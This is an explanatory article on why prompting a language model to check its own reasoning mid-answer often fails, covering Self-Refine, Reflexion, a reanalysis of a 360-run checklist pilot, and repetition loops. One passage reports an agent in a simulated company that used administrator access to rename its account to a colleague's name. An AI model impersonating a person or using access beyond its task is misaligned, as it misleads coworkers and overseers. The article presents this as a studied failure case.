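# Why asking a language model to check its own reasoning mid-answer often fails

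## How a model is asked to check its own work

Inline self-critique is a prompting technique for large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user instructs the model to pause every few steps of a long task, check its reasoning so far and then continue, all within one continuous output, so that it can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. The technique appeals largely because it takes only a few more lines of instruction, with no training, second model or extra software. In experiments, however, it often doesn't improve accuracy, largely because of how language models produce text.

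### Text, one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, short chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An English token averages about four characters, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software running it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. This sequence, the generation stream, only gets longer. If the model writes a wrong total, it can later add "correction: the total is 210", but the wrong total stays in the text, and later tokens still depend on it.

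A model normally stops writing when it produces a special end marker. Developers also set a maximum number of tokens for each request, and output that reaches this limit is cut off, or truncated, as Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes for the Claude models. The user can then lose the whole answer, because the answer usually comes last. Everything the model writes before the answer counts toward the limit, including the hidden reasoning of reasoning models (models trained to write long reasoning before they answer), which OpenAI counts as output tokens.

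Writing before answering is still useful. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its intermediate steps so that later steps can use the partial results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a table of words and numbers, then a list of words whose numbers they had to look up and add. When they had to answer directly, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably do more than six additions in a single turn. With chain of thought, they managed considerably more.

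A model writing a chain of thought can't consult anything outside itself, so a fact it invents in the second step can carry through all the rest. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having the model cycle through thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is free-form reasoning about what to do next. An action is a command, such as a Wikipedia search. An observation is whatever the search returns, which a program pastes into the text before the model continues. Apart from the prompt, observations are the only text the model does not write itself. The researchers tested this with Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several Wikipedia pages. Among the failures they examined by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% with chain of thought and none with ReAct, although faulty reasoning made up a larger share of ReAct's failures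 than of chain of thought's.

### Why early errors matter in long tasks

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies between steps, or recovering from problems along the way. Having many steps is not enough by itself. Examples include fixing a bug that spans several files and answering a question from evidence scattered through a scientific paper.

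In one of their examples of an early error, an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to somebody else and waited. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still reporting that it was waiting.

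Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

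If a task has 50 steps, each dependent on the one before, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.98^50, or about 36%. In general, with accuracy *p* per step, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. Sinha and colleagues use this to calculate that the chance of success drops to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 98% accuracy, it falls to one half after about 34 steps, and at 99%, after about 69.

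The best argument for checking as you go is that errors compound over many steps. In a 50-step answer, a check that fixed half of all errors and never spoiled a correct step would raise accuracy from 98% to 99% per step, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right from 36% to about 60%.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors occur independently and that none are corrected. Real models can do better or worse than it predicts. When Sinha and colleagues edited a chat history to include more wrong answers, the models became less accurate on later turns, even large ones such as DeepSeek-V3. Prompting the models to verify their answers did not fully remove the effect, but Qwen3 models with reasoning mode switched on did not show it.

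By contrast, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, ran 19 models on chains of 20 linked tasks that involved sending commands to an online service. Excluding chains that no model passed, the success rate was 74%, while multiplying the rates for the separate tasks predicted about 41%. The chains were designed to have few links between tasks, which may partly explain why the success rate was higher than predicted. So 36% is a baseline for thinking about long tasks and doesn't predict how any particular model will do.

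*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) assumes that accuracy decays over long tasks, so it splits a task into the smallest possible pieces, gives each to a separate model call and corrects errors piece by piece. Inline self-critique instead keeps all the work in one output and relies on the model to notice its own errors.

### Three ways to arrange a check

Suppose a model is asked to calculate the ticket revenue from a full theatre. The theatre has 20 rows, with one seat in the first row, two in the second, and so on up to 20, and each seat costs $5. The model uses the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which leaves out the last row, and gets 190 seats and $950. The correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 210 seats and $1,050.

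*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) tests a form of **inline self-critique** that adds a five-point checklist to a ReAct prompt. Every three steps, the model must write a reflection block on the state of the work, its consistency, its assumptions, its direction and whether to continue. In the theatre task, the model would choose the formula, count the seats, work out the takings and then write its block. It can draw only on its own unfinished working, and the answer changes only if the model then writes something different. The consistency item doesn't help here because $950 does follow from 190 seats, so the model has to doubt the formula to find the mistake.

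In a **separate-call critique**, a program waits for the finished answer, then sends it with the original question to a model in a new request, with an instruction to find faults. What happens next depends on that model's opinion. If the model reports that the formula drops a row, the program requests a revision, and the answer changes from $950 to $1,050. If the model approves the working, the answer stays at $950.

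*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the best-known version, uses one model with three prompts. The first asks for a draft. The second asks for feedback on the draft, with examples that steer the model towards naming a specific fault and a concrete remedy. The third asks for a rewrite. Besides these examples, the feedback prompt contains only the task and the latest draft, while the rewrite prompt also includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model does not repeat old mistakes. The cycle runs up to four times, stopping early if the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough.

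**External checks.** An external check gets its verdict from something other than a language model's judgement. In the theatre example, a two-line program could add up the numbers from 1 to 20, get 210, compare that with the model's 190 and report a mismatch. The harness, the ordinary program code around the model, can then reject the answer and request another. An external check catches only the errors it tests for, so a program that merely confirmed the answer was a dollar amount would accept the incorrect $950.

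Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. They see circularity as the main difficulty when a model criticises itself, and note that the remedy can also fail, because a model may receive a correct error report and still misjudge the cause.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) combines a model's critique of its own work with a verdict that usually comes from outside the model. The model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The next attempt starts afresh with that reflection in the prompt. In one example from ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated households, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried unsuccessfully to use a lamp there. Starting from the verdict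 that the attempt had failed, the model wrote that the lamp had been on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt.

### Why self-critique looked promising in 2023

The optimism of 2023 had a reasonable basis, because many problems are easier to check than to solve. Confirming that a completed sudoku obeys the rules takes a minute, however long the puzzle took. If the same held for language models, a model that made a mistake while writing might still recognise it on a second look. People revise this way. Madaan and colleagues give the example of someone who drafts "Send me the data ASAP", notices how it sounds and softens it.

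In early tests, Self-Refine improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from 80% to 91%. These models are now several generations old, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The results are still worth examining because the gains came from quite different sources.

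| Method and task | Model | Score before → after (%) | Where the verdict came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, dialogue replies | GPT-4 | 25.4 → 74.6 | The model's own feedback |
| Self-Refine, school maths | GPT-4 | 92.9 → 93.1 | The model's own feedback |
| Self-Refine, school maths | GPT-3.5 | 64.1 → 64.1 | The model's own feedback |
| Self-Refine, school maths | GPT-3.5 | 64.1 → 68.9 | An answer key that flagged wrong answers |
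| Reflexion, HotpotQA with the source text supplied | GPT-4 | 68 → 80 | An answer key |
| Reflexion, HumanEval in Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 → 91.0 | Running tests that the model wrote |
| Reflexion, hard problems in Rust | GPT-4 | 60 → 68 | Running tests that the model wrote |
| Reflexion, hard problems in Rust | GPT-4 | 60 → 52 | The model's own reflection, no tests |

Self-Refine's large gains without outside help came on tasks such as making dialogue livelier or reversing the sentiment of a review, where human judges or GPT-4 picked the version they preferred. These tasks have no single right answer that the feedback could get wrong. The content of the feedback still mattered, since ChatGPT scored 43.2 on sentiment reversal with specific comments and 31.2 with generic ones. On maths the gain was close to zero unless an answer key was used to show the model which answers were wrong. When Madaan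 and colleagues read through 35 unsuccessful attempts at maths and code, they traced only 6% to a faulty rewrite. In nearly all the others, the feedback had put the error in the wrong place or proposed the wrong fix.

Reflexion relied more heavily on outside signals. On HotpotQA, it compared each answer with the correct one to decide whether the model should try again. In ALFWorld, the game reported success, and in the stronger of two set-ups a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. The programming tests were only partly an outside signal, since GPT-4 wrote them but a computer ran them. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, wrong programs passed those tests far more often than on HumanEval, and Reflexion scored slightly below plain GPT-4.

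The Rust experiment best separates the effects of testing and reflection. Without the tests, reflection lowered GPT-4's score below the baseline because the model kept editing programs that already worked. With the tests but no written reflection, it scored 60%, no better than the baseline. Reflection helped only when the tests had shown that there was a problem. This detail is easy to miss, and even Tayal and colleagues credit the 91% on HumanEval to "verbal self-reflection alone".

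Within the year, Jie Huang and colleagues cast doubt on the reasoning results, reporting that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Several rounds of critique also use tokens that the model could have used for several fresh attempts.

Inline self-critique asks the model to check its work within the same answer, without the fresh request used in Self-Refine or the test results used in Reflexion. Huang tried it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two open models from 2024 trained to follow requests but not specially trained for long reasoning, and it went wrong in four main ways. In some runs, the model repeated the same phrase or sequence of steps until something stopped it. In many reflection blocks, it filled in the checklist with stock text, reported no problem and continued. Reflection also mostly left the answer unchanged, whether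 it was right or wrong. Finally, the added text used up the token allowance, which cut some outputs short.

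## A 360-run test of self-critique inside the answer

Huang ran this pilot study to find out whether a prompt alone could get a model to catch its own mistakes. Huang tested three methods on two models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using ten problems from each of six sets, for 360 runs in all. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so the choice of each token was partly random. Huang used a single random seed, so each model attempted each problem only once per method.

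In direct answering, the model worked through the problem step by step in one pass. The other two methods were ReAct, which cycles through thoughts, actions and observations, and ReAct with the checklist added. The effect of the checklist is the difference in score between the two ReAct versions. Comparing ReAct plus the checklist with direct answering would also include the effect of the ReAct format.

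Every three steps, the model fills in the five-point checklist described earlier. Its consistency line is for contradictions with earlier steps, and its assumptions line is for anything the model has assumed without support.

The six problem sets involve quite different tasks. AIME consists of problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. In ProofWriter, the model decides whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and in FinQA it calculates figures from company financial reports. The model plans household actions in ALFRED, answers questions about scientific papers in QASPER, and tries to fix real bugs from open-source software in SWE-bench Lite.

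### How the checklist scored

Huang published accuracy for four of the six sets. The figures below are percentages. Action recall is the share of the required actions that appear in the model's plan. An answer is correct on one FinQA measure if it is within 1% of the correct figure, and on the other if it is within 5%.

| Task and measure | Qwen, direct | Qwen, ReAct | Qwen, checklist | Llama, direct | Llama, ReAct | Llama, checklist |
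|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, exact answer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| ProofWriter, correct answer | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| ALFRED, action recall | 100 | 90 | 93 | 92 | 90 | 88 |
| ALFRED, correct order | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| FinQA, within 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| FinQA, within 5% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

According to Huang, the checklist version "never outperforms either baseline on any domain for either model". The table supports this for direct answers, which the checklist version scored below in ten of twelve comparisons and matched in two. The claim is not quite true for ReAct. The checklist version scored lower in five comparisons and the same in five, but higher in two, both on ALFRED. Qwen's action recall was 93% with the checklist and 90% with ReAct. Llama put the actions in the correct order 60% of the time with the checklist and 50%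 with ReAct, a difference of one plan out of ten.

The paper's appendix makes a weaker claim that does hold: the checklist version never wins a category. It came closest in a three-way tie on ProofWriter with Qwen.

ReAct without the checklist also scored below direct answering in eight of the twelve comparisons. On ALFRED, for example, Qwen's score for correct order fell from 80% with direct answering to 60% with ReAct, and adding the checklist left it at 60%. So a good part of the checklist version's shortfall against direct answering was there before Huang added any self-critique.

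Even ReAct's shortfall may be mostly chance. When Huang later ran ReAct and direct answering on 300 problems with three seeds, ReAct averaged 26.5% across the two models and direct answering averaged 26.9%. Huang never ran the checklist on those problems, so nobody knows whether its deficit would also have shrunk.

### Problems with the scoring

The table has no rows for QASPER or SWE-bench, which together account for 120 of the 360 runs. Huang probably left out SWE-bench because every score was zero. Huang's scorer gives zero to any answer that isn't in the standard format for a code change, and all the earlier methods produced prose. Huang gives no reason for leaving out QASPER. The claim about "any domain" therefore rests on published scores for four domains.

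The FinQA rows are also doubtful. In the pilot, direct answering got one of the ten problems right with each model. In Huang's main experiment, it got 82% right with Qwen and 78% with Llama on the 50 problems that included those ten. Bad luck can't explain a gap that large, because a model that gets 80% of such problems right has about a four in a million chance of getting no more than one out of ten.

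Huang had changed the FinQA scoring in between, and the old scorer had probably been marking correct answers wrong. Direct answering averaged 15.0% over the 300 problems with the pilot's scoring and 26.9% with the new scoring. FinQA is one of six equally sized sets, so a rise of about 70 points there would account for the whole difference.

A faulty scorer can hurt some methods more than others. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a test of Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its own claims, answers them and then revises. In about a quarter of the answers on formation energy, the model typed a minus sign that the scoring program could not read, and the share of such answers differed between methods. This inflated Chain-of-Verification's error rate, which after correction was 29.5%, against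 31.3% without the method. The paper counts this as no improvement. Formatting could have distorted Huang's FinQA comparison in a similar way, since the three methods lay out their answers differently.

ALFRED has the opposite problem, because its measures in the pilot were lenient. Qwen's direct answers included 100% of the required actions. In the main experiment, Huang scored the whole sequence of actions, and direct answering got 1.6% with Qwen and 0.6% with Llama. The checklist's wins over ReAct in two cells are therefore weak evidence that the plans would have worked.

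### What ten problems per cell can reveal

The most striking result is on AIME, where the checklist version solved 0 of 20 across both models, ReAct solved 2 and direct answering solved 3. These numbers are too small to show that the checklist made the models worse at mathematics.

The usual formula for the standard error of a score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. When *p* is zero, the formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that 20 failures prove the model can never succeed. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real benchmark that also had 20 questions. For small tests, it recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when every answer is wrong.

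The checklist succeeded 0 times out of 20 (95% Wilson interval 0% to 16%), and direct answering succeeded 3 times out of 20 (5% to 36%). A true success rate of 10% would be compatible with both results.

Comparing the methods problem by problem is also inconclusive. The design implies that every method faced the same ten problems. If so, direct answering and the checklist version had different results on exactly three, because direct answering solved three and the checklist version solved none. If the two methods were equally good, each of those three results would be equally likely to favor either method, and all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time.

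At the usual 5% significance threshold, this test requires at least six differing cases, all in the same direction. In a cell of ten problems, that is a change of at least 60 percentage points. The largest gap in the table between the checklist version and either baseline is 20 points.

Direct answering may also have been a little lucky on AIME in the pilot. It solved 10% of the problems with Qwen and 20% with Llama, but only 4% and 12% over all 50 AIME problems in Huang's main experiment, which used a compressed version of Llama. At those lower rates, a method as good as direct answering would fail all 20 of the pilot's AIME attempts about 19% of the time. Some of Llama's successes may have come from memory rather than reasoning, since Huang's check for memorisation flagged four of ten sampled AIME problems for that model.

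Running each problem only once adds to the uncertainty. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small reasoning models the same mathematics tests 20 times, changing only the random seed. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, and varied most on the smallest tests, including the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The pilot used a third as many AIME problems and ran each one once. Its models were much larger and of a different type, so their scores may vary by a different amount.

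The pilot is stronger evidence against a large benefit than for harm. If the checklist had raised accuracy on AIME to 30%, for instance, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been less than one in a thousand. The checklist version didn't beat direct answering in any of the twelve comparisons, but those comparisons aren't all independent. Both ALFRED measures score the same plans, and both FinQA measures score the same answers. FinQA's scorer was also probably faulty. The pilot could easily have missed a gain or loss of a few points.

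### More contradictions but no better answers

Huang also measured what the models wrote before giving their final answers. The averages below cover all six problem sets, including the two without published accuracy.

| Measure | Qwen, direct | Qwen, ReAct | Qwen, checklist | Llama, direct | Llama, ReAct | Llama, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts per run | 0.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
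| Actions per run | 0.6 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Reflections per run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Runs with backtracking (%) | 2 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Runs with a contradiction (%) | 8 | 10 | 52 | 13 | 12 | 42 |
| Runs with a final answer (%) | 55 | 98 | 100 | 8 | 95 | 98 |

With the checklist, the share of runs containing a "contradiction" rose from 10% to 52% for Qwen and from 12% to 42% for Llama. Huang calls this "substantially more contradiction detection". Taken at face value, it would mean that the models noticed problems in about half their runs but failed to fix them, so their weakness would be in correcting errors rather than spotting them.

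A more mundane explanation is that some of the reported contradictions may not be real. Huang doesn't say how they were found, but a simple way would be to search the text for words such as "contradiction". The checklist makes the model write such words even when nothing is wrong. In the typical reflection block that Huang prints, the consistency line reads "No contradictions with earlier steps", which a word search would count as a contradiction.

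This is a conjecture, but several other numbers in the paper support it. Huang examined 100 of Qwen's reflection blocks and found that only 8 raised a genuine issue or led to a change of course. Yet Qwen's 52% contradiction rate means that about 31 of its 60 checklist runs had a "contradiction". The count of reflections looks equally loose, since Llama averaged 2.5 per run but Huang found no proper reflection block in 85% of its runs.

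The figures for final answers conflict with the accuracy table. Llama is recorded as giving a final answer in only 5 of its 60 direct runs (8%), but the accuracy table shows 7 correct answers for those 60 runs: 2 on AIME, 4 on ProofWriter and 1 on FinQA. At least two correct answers must therefore have come from runs recorded as having no final answer. The program probably looked for a label such as "Final answer", which the ReAct format encourages and a plain response often lacks.

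Backtracking also rose, from about 2 runs in 60 to 6 for Qwen and from 3 to 8 for Llama. Some of this increase may be real, but reflection changed the answer in only one of the 120 checklist runs. Reading those runs would show what the models were doing, but the results Huang lists as released cover direct answering and nine versions of the later harness, not the checklist runs.

Other researchers have had trouble with this kind of counting. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) searched 40,000 model responses for words that suggest self-reflection, such as "recheck". Even a short, carefully chosen word list produced false positives. Having GPT-4o-mini read the responses removed many of them, but it also misclassified some long, complicated responses.

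A better approach is to score the form of a check separately from its substance. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) does this for a seven-step checking procedure, using models from the same family as Huang's Qwen. One measure records only whether the response has a section with the right sort of heading. Another reserves its top level for responses in which the model actually carries out the diagnostic check. Two AI raters score the responses without knowing which prompt produced each one. Under such a scheme, a line saying that there are no contradictions would count as form only.

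Reflection can also change what a system does without improving its output much. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) used openPangu-Embedded-7B, a small reasoning model, to build an agent that read up to 50 machine-learning papers and listed the datasets they used. One version judged its intermediate results by fixed rules, and another also had the model reflect on them. Adding reflection changed the agent's recorded behaviour substantially but improved its output only modestly. Like the pilot, the study ran each version only once, and the researchers had no complete answer key.

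### Other prompts and newer models

The pilot tested one wording of one checklist, at one interval, in one author's implementation, so a different prompt might do better. *ReflAct* (2025), a separate method despite the similar name, has the model reflect at every step on its current situation in relation to its goal. It outperformed ReAct on three sets of text-based tasks, including ALFWorld, with every model tested. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, just stating the situation or the goal did worse than ReAct, so the gain depended on reasoning about how the two relate.

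ReflAct's prompt directs the model towards what to do next, while most of Huang's checklist is about whether something has already gone wrong. The model in ReflAct also receives a new observation from the game after each action, which gives it outside information to reflect on.

The gains do not always carry over to a new setting. *MetaAct* (2026) compared ReflAct with ReAct on 60 simulated science tasks, using a different underlying model from the original study and keeping the instructions, examples and step limit the same. Both methods completed 3 of the 60 tasks. ReflAct made more progress on the tasks it failed, raising the average partial score from 27.5 to 31.9, and took 27% fewer steps. But it used about 11% more tokens and did not prevent the irreversible mistake that ruined many of the runs.

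Nobody appears to have repeated Huang's pilot on newer models. Huang's main experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, but it only compared direct answering with the harness. The closest evidence comes from studies that set up the check differently, and their results are more mixed than the pilot's.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open models, including some reasoning models, to revise their answers in a second request. The test sets had 1,319 to 3,270 questions, enough to detect much smaller effects than the pilot could. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found improvements across its tasks, most consistently where answers were easy to verify, although some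 of the stronger models gained little. A failure of inline self-critique on two models therefore doesn't show that self-critique fails in general.

*Vestrum* (2026), which covers agents on more recent models, describes several self-checks that its developers tried and dropped while building a harness. Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on different sets of tasks. In one design, the agent wrote and graded its own tests before editing anything. The results were identical to those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at 1.3 times the cost. In another, the agent graded its finished work against each requirement, which brought gains on two tasks and new losses on others, at 1.9 times the cost. The developers kept some self-checks. The one they kept for a set of tasks using GPT-4o-mini compared each entry in the agent's notebook with the source text and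 a log of its actions, so the model had a record to check against.

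## Repetition loops

In Huang's pilot, some outputs repeated the same phrase dozens or hundreds of times until they hit the token limit. This happened in 4 of the 60 checklist runs with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 16%) and in 14 of the 60 with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (23%, interval 14% to 35%). The rate was close to zero for both models with direct answering or plain ReAct.

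Chance is unlikely to explain the Llama result. If none of the ReAct runs looped, the two methods differed on 14 problems, and only the checklist looped on those. Two methods equally prone to looping would produce a split that lopsided about once in 8,000 comparisons. For Qwen, the same calculation gives one in eight, so its four loops could be due to chance.

### From answer to loop

In Huang's account, a model prompted to reflect reaches an answer, writes a question such as "is this correct?", and responds by restating the answer. That leads back to the question, and the cycle continues until the output reaches its limit. In the theatre task, the model would write that 190 seats at $5 each make $950, question whether this is correct, and repeat the same calculation without ever mentioning the faulty formula.

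In the pilot, Huang recorded a final answer in all 60 of Qwen's checklist runs and in 59 of Llama's 60, so at least 13 of Llama's 14 looping runs contained an answer. This is consistent with loops beginning after the answer, but the direct runs showed that the count of recorded answers is unreliable.

The chain comes from reading transcripts, and Huang did not test it with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. The comparison with plain ReAct suggests that something about the checklist made Llama loop, but the checklist has five items, lengthens the output and appears every three steps. Any of these could be responsible. Huang could have allowed only one check per problem, for example, or ended the output at the first final answer.

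### Why loops start

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for loops in a more controlled setting, without a checklist. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, they gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, the mathematics competition that Huang also used. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

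The rule is strict because mathematical writing often repeats itself for good reason. With a looser rule of ten words or tokens appearing ten times, the loop rate of one small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, rose from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases were false alarms, such as an expression the model had reused. Loop rates from studies that define loops differently are therefore not directly comparable.

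Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in learning. A language model learns to imitate its training text, and at many points that text could either move forward or repeat an earlier point. Repetition is easy to imitate because it only requires copying, whereas moving forward may require picking the one right step from several that look equally plausible.

Their Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In the training text, every situation is followed by its correct step with probability 1 − *p* and by an easy action, the same one everywhere, with probability *p*. If the model can't tell the situations apart, it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them, and the set that best fits the training text matches the overall frequencies. The easy action therefore gets probability *p*, and each of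 the *n* correct steps gets only (1 − *p*)/*n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy action has probability 0.3, and each of the five steps forward has probability 0.14. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable option, so it picks the easy action even though the training text moved forward 70% of the time. The easy action is the most probable option whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which here means three or more indistinguishable steps. If the easy action leads back to the same point, the model picks it again.

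The researchers trained a small neural network on walks through a simple graph to see whether it would behave like this. Each walk led from a start node to a hub with five branches, and the goal was at the end of one branch. At every node, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is much easier to learn than choosing the right branch.

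At temperature 0, the trained network often moved back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches, which made the right choice easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, published after a reader pointed out a data-handling error and the researchers retrained their networks.

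A model can also loop when no step is especially hard to learn. In a second version of the task, each training walk followed randomly chosen branches out of five, returning to the start after each dead end. The network learned to give the branches nearly equal probabilities, but some stayed slightly more probable than others. On 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, the most probable branch was the same as on the previous visit. At temperature 0, the network always takes the most probable branch, however small the difference, so it went down its most-visited branch about 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in 44% of walks. With some randomness, it found the goal in about 99% of walks.

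OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in a loop on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and wrote that something was wrong. Then it started again, and several times it made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. Flagging the problem didn't help, because each new attempt repeated the same reasoning.

The researchers cut this text off at the first contradiction and had two models continue it 50 times each at a temperature of 0.7. The models were OpenThinker3-1.5B itself and QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. By GPT-5's count, QwQ-32B fixed the mistake all 50 times and OpenThinker3-1.5B 19 times. But when QwQ-32B took over much later, after the smaller model had settled into its final loop, it got stuck in the same loop in all five of its continuations at temperature 0. Text that is already repeating can apparently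 trap a model that would have avoided the loop if it had started earlier.

Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 as the loop went on. The researchers reproduced this in the graph task by including walks that only looped as one in every thousand training examples. These examples were too rare to change how the network's walks began, but once a walk started looping, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1.

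### Model size, difficulty and the Phi-4 exception

At temperature 0, all nine reasoning models looped on some AIME problems. Larger models looped less than smaller ones from the same family. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the rate was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Harder problems also produced more loops. For OpenThinker3-1.5B, the rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. Both patterns fit the proposition, because a weaker model or a harder problem should leave more next steps that the model can't tell apart.

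Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, looping more on easy problems than on hard ones. Pipis and colleagues read the outputs and found that these models often reached an answer, began to present it and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The models reached an answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck this way. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, but it is the closest parallel to Huang's account because the loop starts after the problem is solved.

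### Why loops persist

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked more closely at what happens inside a model before and during a loop. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places, while others involve keeping track of many possibilities, as in puzzles about who is lying.

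Repetition loops include numerical loops, in which the model repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which it repeats one or more sentences. Qwen3-32B fell into a statement loop on a puzzle about twelve truth-tellers and liars. It found two consistent solutions, then wrote that a puzzle should have only one, that it had probably made a mistake and that it would try another approach. Instead, it kept repeating the same passage.

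Statement loops are a better comparison for self-critique than numerical loops, whose count may include some correct answers. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop if the model writes each digit as a separate token.

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping outputs with 50 normal ones and found that words such as "Wait" and "But" became unusually frequent before a statement loop, peaking just before the repetition started. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, also shifted towards these words. The researchers conclude that such words help to trigger the loop. However, being stuck may cause both the words and the loop, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

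The model starts repeating ideas before it repeats exact wording. The researchers grouped sentences by the model's internal activity while it wrote them, so sentences with similar meanings tended to fall into the same group. Well before any sentence recurred word for word, the output was cycling through the same few groups as the model rephrased the same thoughts, often doubts about its own work. A program that only looks for repeated phrases would miss this stage.

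Once the wording repeats, entropy falls almost to zero. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so one continuation is now nearly certain. Duan and colleagues link this to attention. The models they examined attend mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones, roughly the last 128. In a loop, the recent tokens are all repetitions, so the model draws most heavily on a pattern that favours another repetition.

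### Loop rates by type of model

LoopBench covered 32 model set-ups, all using models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the lowest and highest rates in each group. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6, the same as in Huang's pilot, and the commercial services ran at their default settings.

| Type of model | Set-ups tested | Numerical loops (%) | Statement loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
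| Open, base (no training to follow requests) | 3 | 14–21 | 0.2–2.1 |
| Open, instruction-tuned | 5 | 18–25 | 0–2.9 |
| Open, reasoning | 12 | 9–30 | 4.3–44.9 |
| Commercial service, reasoning off | 6 | 7–19 | 0–1.4 |
| Commercial service, reasoning on | 6 | 4–19 | 0.3–4.9 |

Numerical loops occurred in every group, but statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models. Among the commercial services, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall rates, at 5% to 7% whether reasoning was on or off. LoopBench is designed to provoke loops, so ordinary use should produce far fewer. On AIME 2025, only one of the twelve commercial set-ups looped at all.

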